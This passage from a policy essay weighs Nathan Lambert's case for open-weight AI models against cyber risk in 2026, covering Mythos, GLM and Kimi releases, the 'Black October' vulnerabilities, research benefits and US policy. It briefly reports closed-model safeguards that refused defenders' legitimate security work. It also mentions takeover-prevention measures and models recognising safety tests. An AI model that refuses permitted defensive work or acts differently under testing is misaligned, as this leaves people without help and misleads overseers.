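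He also argued that an attacker needs hardware and a harness (the software that gives a model tools and lets it act) as well as the weights. Lambert guessed that Mythos might have about 8 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for the largest open models, and that running it would take on the order of 100 Nvidia H100 processors and cost about $10,000 a day. He wrote that an open equivalent would strengthen the best attackers, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager".

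The essay was less dismissive than its title. Lambert acknowledged that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which publishing a text model's weights becomes morally grey. If open models kept pace and Mythos turned out not to help defenders much, he wanted better monitoring of specific open-model capabilities and, if needed, an attempt to regulate them. He objected to treating this as a reason to stop open models in general. It is unclear how many people wanted to stop them. In August, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that over a hundred companies had publicly supported open weights and that nobody admitted to leading the other side. Parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because the best open models were Chinese, but had not explicitly asked for a full ban.

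The hardware argument weakened quickly. In June a Chinese developer released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, wrote that anyone could run it privately on eight H200 processors, a newer Nvidia chip. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos, so its release does not refute Lambert's estimate, but an ordinary criminal group could obtain eight processors. Saxe thought attackers had held back from closed models partly because the provider could see what they were doing, a risk they avoid by running a model on their own hardware.

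Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with the test. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the UK AI Security Institute judged GLM-5.2 to be only four to seven months behind the best models. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the institute and its American counterpart found better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest closed models. By late October, a new Moonshot model had scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index but about 20 points lower on a test of scientific work, as Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand discussed on their podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026). Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 4 November. Early users disagreed about how good the model was, so the index may overstate its ability. Even so, the result fits poorly with Lambert's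 April forecast that open models would fall behind in general ability.

A lag helps only if defenders can use the time. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* makes this point about the defences proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nearly all of which assume that bad actors do not have the weights. Monitoring requests to a closed model for a year does not prepare anyone for an open model that nobody monitors, whereas repairing software in that time does help because the repairs work against every attacker.

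Saxe accepted that open models were only a few months behind and that fine-tuning could make them more useful to attackers than closed ones. But in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argued that defenders outnumber attackers, have more processors, and can check their software before releasing it, and that a skilled team could already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. Since attackers have open models anyway, he thought that keeping the best closed models from defenders mostly hurts defenders. He also wanted American laboratories to publish more weights. His point about closed models is persuasive, but it takes the existing open models as given, so it cannot show that a more capable open model would add little danger.

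Andrew Ng argued in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that closed models were doing the damage. By Ng's account, people working with a closed model accidentally set off a serious cyberattack in July 2026. The defenders got help from an open model because safeguards on other closed models made those useless to them. Lambert also wrote about a run of attacks by unreleased frontier models in *Lessons from the hacks* (2026). These incidents show that closed models are not a safe baseline and that open models are useful for defense. We can learn little from them about what a criminal could do with the same abilities and no provider watching.

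### What Lambert concedes about cyber risk

Lambert went further in *The Cyber Risk Discourse is Broken* on 6 October 2026, writing that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had since reached the level of Mythos, and that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. He said that people who warned about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm and were "set up to be wrong".

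Then a wave of critical vulnerabilities emerged in widely used software, including the PHP programming language and the code-hosting service GitLab, and more hacks were reported. People began calling the period "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert returned to his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

Lambert conceded that he should have specified what he meant by "fine", and was no longer sure the word suited an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also said he should have given more credit to the people in AI safety who had reasonably described a new period of instability. He admitted that he was not a cybersecurity expert and was nervous about his position, because little separates technology companies having to work harder from public infrastructure going down.

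But he wrote that he "largely" stood by the earlier piece. The strain on emergency security teams seemed to him a sign that the system was working, and he thought people are good at muddling through and patching immediate problems. He said his view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance. He also still thought prominent people had exaggerated. His examples were the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic, which had warned that if such capabilities spread, the fallout "could be severe". He found Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, but said the chaos had so far been confined to people running large digital products.

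Lambert cited work by the research group Epoch AI to show that a vulnerability is only one part of an attack. Its staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to set up the site and get people to visit it. This argument resembles the earlier one about knowledge and bioweapons, but it is weaker here because the model supplied the hard part, and criminals lure people to web pages every day.

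GLM-5.3 is also an imperfect test of what an April leak would have done. It came out by early September at the latest, after defenders had spent months using Mythos to find and repair flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work was done. The quiet September is therefore decent evidence that the delay was useful, but only weak evidence that it was unnecessary. By Lambert's account, an open model matched Mythos within five months of its announcement, slightly sooner than the shortest delay he had called a blessing.

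Mowshowitz agreed with part of Lambert's reading of October. In *AI #192* (2026), published the day before Lambert's essay, he wrote that security testers and well-meaning hackers had so far carried out most of the important hacks, so there had not been major damage. He thought this was "borrowed time". The numbers of vulnerabilities and hacks can't show who is right about open weights, because both include flaws that people found with closed models. To estimate the marginal risk, we would need to know which attacks used open models and whether the attackers could have succeeded without them.

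## What open models give research and what restrictions would cost

Lambert's case also depends on open models doing a lot of good. In his anniversary post on Interconnects, he wrote that they help academics and regulators keep up with the companies selling AI. Academics can study the models and build on them, and regulators can examine a system directly instead of relying on the access its developer arranges. He also expected openness to make power less concentrated.

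Lambert had fully open models in mind. Meta was the leading publisher of open weights at the time, and he thought it released them to weaken its competitors. That was a sensible strategy for Meta, but the company could stop releasing them whenever its strategy changed.

Open weights have since proved useful to regulators. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) identified a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu as the open-weight model most capable of hacking so far. Zhipu is on a US trade blacklist, but NIST did not need its permission to examine a model that anyone could download. However, such access comes too late for a regulator to stop a model's release, and criminals can download the model too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there is no way to make sure every copy receives safety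 updates.

### What OLMo adds to a set of weights

Someone who has only a model's weights can run it, fine-tune it and measure its internal activity. To check whether an answer came from a particular training document, or to change the data and retrain to see what difference it makes, they also need the training data and code, which OLMo provides. Lambert called his work on these models "white rice research". Much of it is writing documentation and maintaining large datasets, which is dull but lets new groups take up ideas that Ai2 had no time to finish.

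The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues required more than model weights, because the team had to search and change the training data. Nobody outside Meta could have done this with Llama 2. The team trained its own models rather than starting from OLMo, but a fully open release gives other groups the materials for this kind of experiment.

The reader who objected to Lambert's word "disproven" also made probably the best argument for releasing models like OLMo. Once Llama is public, releasing OLMo too helps researchers enormously while adding little that a criminal could use. This argument holds only if OLMo is no more capable than the models already available. That was usually true, and Lambert described Ai2's models as solid but "maybe not quite beating Meta's Llamas". The argument doesn't support a developer who wants to publish the most capable model in the world.

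### Whether openness helps safety research

Open weights could still make AI more dangerous overall if they speed up AI development more than they speed up safety research. In a 2024 online discussion, one participant argued that they mostly help safety, because finished weights reveal little about how to train more capable models. Much safety research, the participant said, involves checking the properties of a finished model, which is easier with the weights. Another participant added that safety research is more neglected, so newcomers are more likely to find easy improvements there.

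Another participant cited Stable Diffusion as a counterexample. This open image generator was never the most advanced, but people outside the company used it to develop new ways of controlling images, keeping characters consistent and merging several models into one. They were beginning to do similar things with language models. The defender of openness replied that merging had probably contributed almost nothing to capabilities, and that people would have made the useful advances in AI agents through paid services anyway.

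A third participant agreed that the help to safety research probably outweighed the costs in 2024, but thought releasing the weights of sufficiently advanced models would be very bad. The participant argued that most measures against an AI takeover would become impossible to apply consistently, because somebody would run the model without them. They wanted companies that publish weights near the frontier to say in advance what would make them stop publishing.

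The size of the benefit to safety research also depends on which models researchers use. Greenblatt estimated that dangerous releases might still do more good than harm, largely because of this benefit, but a commenter thought he had exaggerated it. The commenter found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, V3 and R1. They were using much smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of R1. Someone pointed out in reply that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and predicted that they would move to somewhat larger models over time.

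Later figures mostly support the commenter. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for roughly 75% of downloads. That share probably exaggerates the preference for small models, since automated tests download them repeatedly, while a company may download a large model once and use it for years. It also covers all users, not just safety researchers.

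*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand. Researchers mainly validate new versions of the tool on models of 1 or 2 billion parameters before trying larger ones. For models above 10 billion parameters, the main open resources cover only two generations of Google's Gemma.

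*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) studied 157,446 scientific papers that used language models. Of the 2026 papers that used several families of models, 87% included an open-weight family and 26% included DeepSeek. These figures do not separate DeepSeek's largest models from its small ones, or safety research from other science.

If safety researchers mostly need small models, their work is a good reason to publish small models and a much weaker reason to publish the most capable ones. The commenter added that small models will take longer to become useful to bioterrorists, and that developers can filter virology out of small models' training data without losing many customers, because most customers prefer large models. But some behaviour worth studying, such as recognising a safety test, may appear only in very capable models.

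Lambert told Turing Post that open models would drive the next ten years of AI research, although he did not believe they would ever catch up with closed ones. If he is right, most of that research could continue under a limit on the most capable open releases, provided the limit stayed well above the capability of the models researchers use.

### Concentration of power

Lambert considers it obvious that open models reduce the concentration of power, and some people who worry about AI safety largely agree. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that there are ways to enter a future of advanced AI as "free yeomen rather than corporate serfs" without open weights, but they are fewer and harder. Developers can't recall open weights once they release them. That is why a dangerous release is so worrying, but it also protects users, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using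 it whatever the developer later decides.

Holding the weights gives people only some of the power, though. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) notes that running large models takes continuous access to expensive processors, so most users depend on a few hosting companies. Lambert similarly conceded in 2024 that few organisations have the resources to take part and that openness mainly makes their decisions visible. By November 2026 he was more worried. His *Open-source AI without Jensen* said that Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much computing capacity that hosts of open models struggled to get enough chips. With little price competition between hosts, he expected closed laboratories to win on economies of scale.

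A few companies also dominate open model development. Lambert and Brand found that Alibaba's Qwen models were the basis for 69% of new derivative models in February 2026. In the United States, the effort relied heavily on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lambert thought much of the company's funding would end after Huang resigned. Open weights still give people a useful fallback if closed developers raise prices or refuse service, but very few of them could build the next model themselves.

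### The China argument

In his July 2024 post on Interconnects, Lambert argued that anything slowing American open models would heavily favour China. He wrote that people always turn to some open alternative, even if it is not the best product. Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers were already releasing models steadily, which was easier because the open ecosystem mostly needed fairly small ones. He thought the United States might lose control of this technology through its own regulation, and that this was a bigger threat than Chinese infiltration of national laboratories.

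Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, according to Lambert and Brand. Their figures show 97 million downloads for Chinese models in March 2025, against 177 million for American models, and 1.15 billion by March 2026, against 723 million. Lambert is not a neutral observer, as the figures grew out of his campaign for American open models, but data from OpenRouter, a service through which people run models, show an even larger shift.

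American restrictions did not cause the shift to Chinese open models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and American companies remained free to publish their weights. Lambert and Brand's account suggests a simpler explanation, that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and use of Meta's models on OpenRouter then collapsed. Had there been restrictions, the shift might have been faster or larger. American models can still do well when companies release good ones. Six months after its release, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of similar size had at the same age.

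The shift also looks smaller among scientists outside China. Dunivin estimated that, among 2026 papers relying on a single model family, 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. Another 18.5% of the papers with no visible link to China used other open-weight models.

An American release could be dangerous even if restrictions would help Chinese developers. If an equally capable Chinese model is already public, the American one adds little danger, because an attacker can use either. A more capable American model adds whatever danger comes from its extra capability. Lambert's argument is therefore strong for releases up to the level of the best Chinese open model. Above that level, he would have to argue that the strategic benefit justifies the extra danger.

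His argument also assumes that Chinese developers will reach a given level whatever American companies do. The House Homeland Security Committee disputes this, saying that much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from distillation, here meaning training on the outputs of American models. If so, better protection of closed American models would also slow Chinese open models. Lambert accepts that Anthropic should protect its models but does not want the government to do it for the company. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced several new defences against distillation in October.

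### The ban Lambert expected

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality. A week later, Lambert and the writer Kevin Xu warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that open models might be restricted next.

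They argued that open-source software had supported education, innovation and competition for more than three decades, and that AI did not change this. Linux, for instance, had weakened Microsoft's monopoly. They acknowledged that open models reaching frontier capabilities might be worth monitoring for security, but thought openness generally makes AI safer because more people can find and fix problems.

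The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it looks. Lawfare points out that most "open-source" models are much less open than the term suggests. A programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. Fixes are also less effective for models, because someone who wants help with an attack will keep the version that gives it, whereas most Linux users want the latest security fix.

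On 12 July, Lambert (2026) wrote in *6 months to live for open models* that the most likely American action was a ban or indefinite delay for any open model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and that he expected this within six months. He argued that a ban in the United States alone would fail because criminals could still get the model while law-abiding Americans lost access. Only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become, he argued, and the world was not close to one. He wanted an American company to release an equally capable open model soon, to calm the debate and stop people seeing the issue as a Chinese threat.

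The White House's next move, by contrast, favored open models. In June, President Trump had signed an order giving the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials showed AI companies a framework for testing them. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework asks companies to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities but exempts American open-weight models, at least until they become much more capable. On safety grounds, the exemption is odd, because a company can still withdraw or repair a closed model after release. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was therefore unclear exactly which models the framework covered.

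Other measures were aimed at Chinese models. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Zhou wrote in mid-October that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China jointly made recommendations under five headings, none of which is a ban. The headings include building an American alternative, finding out which Chinese models Americans use, and punishing illicit distillation.

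These measures mostly respond to who made a model and do little to limit what criminals could do with it. An American open model with the same hacking ability as Zhipu's would be just as useful to them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain more broadly that governments from Brussels to Beijing are promoting open AI while leaving its risks largely unaddressed.

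By early December, Lambert's prediction had about five weeks left. GLM-5.3 had already passed his threshold, since he judged it equal to Mythos, and no ban had followed. In his November essay, he still wrote that open models were one strong Chinese release away from a crisis, and he feared careless state laws followed by national ones. He added that no popular Chinese open-weight model had yet driven a major hack, but that it was only a matter of time.

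Alexander predicted in August that governments would ban open weights once they caused serious, visible harm. Such harm may already have happened. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks did not lead to an American ban within two months, but they happened in another country, and it is unclear how much the attacker depended on the model's weights being public.
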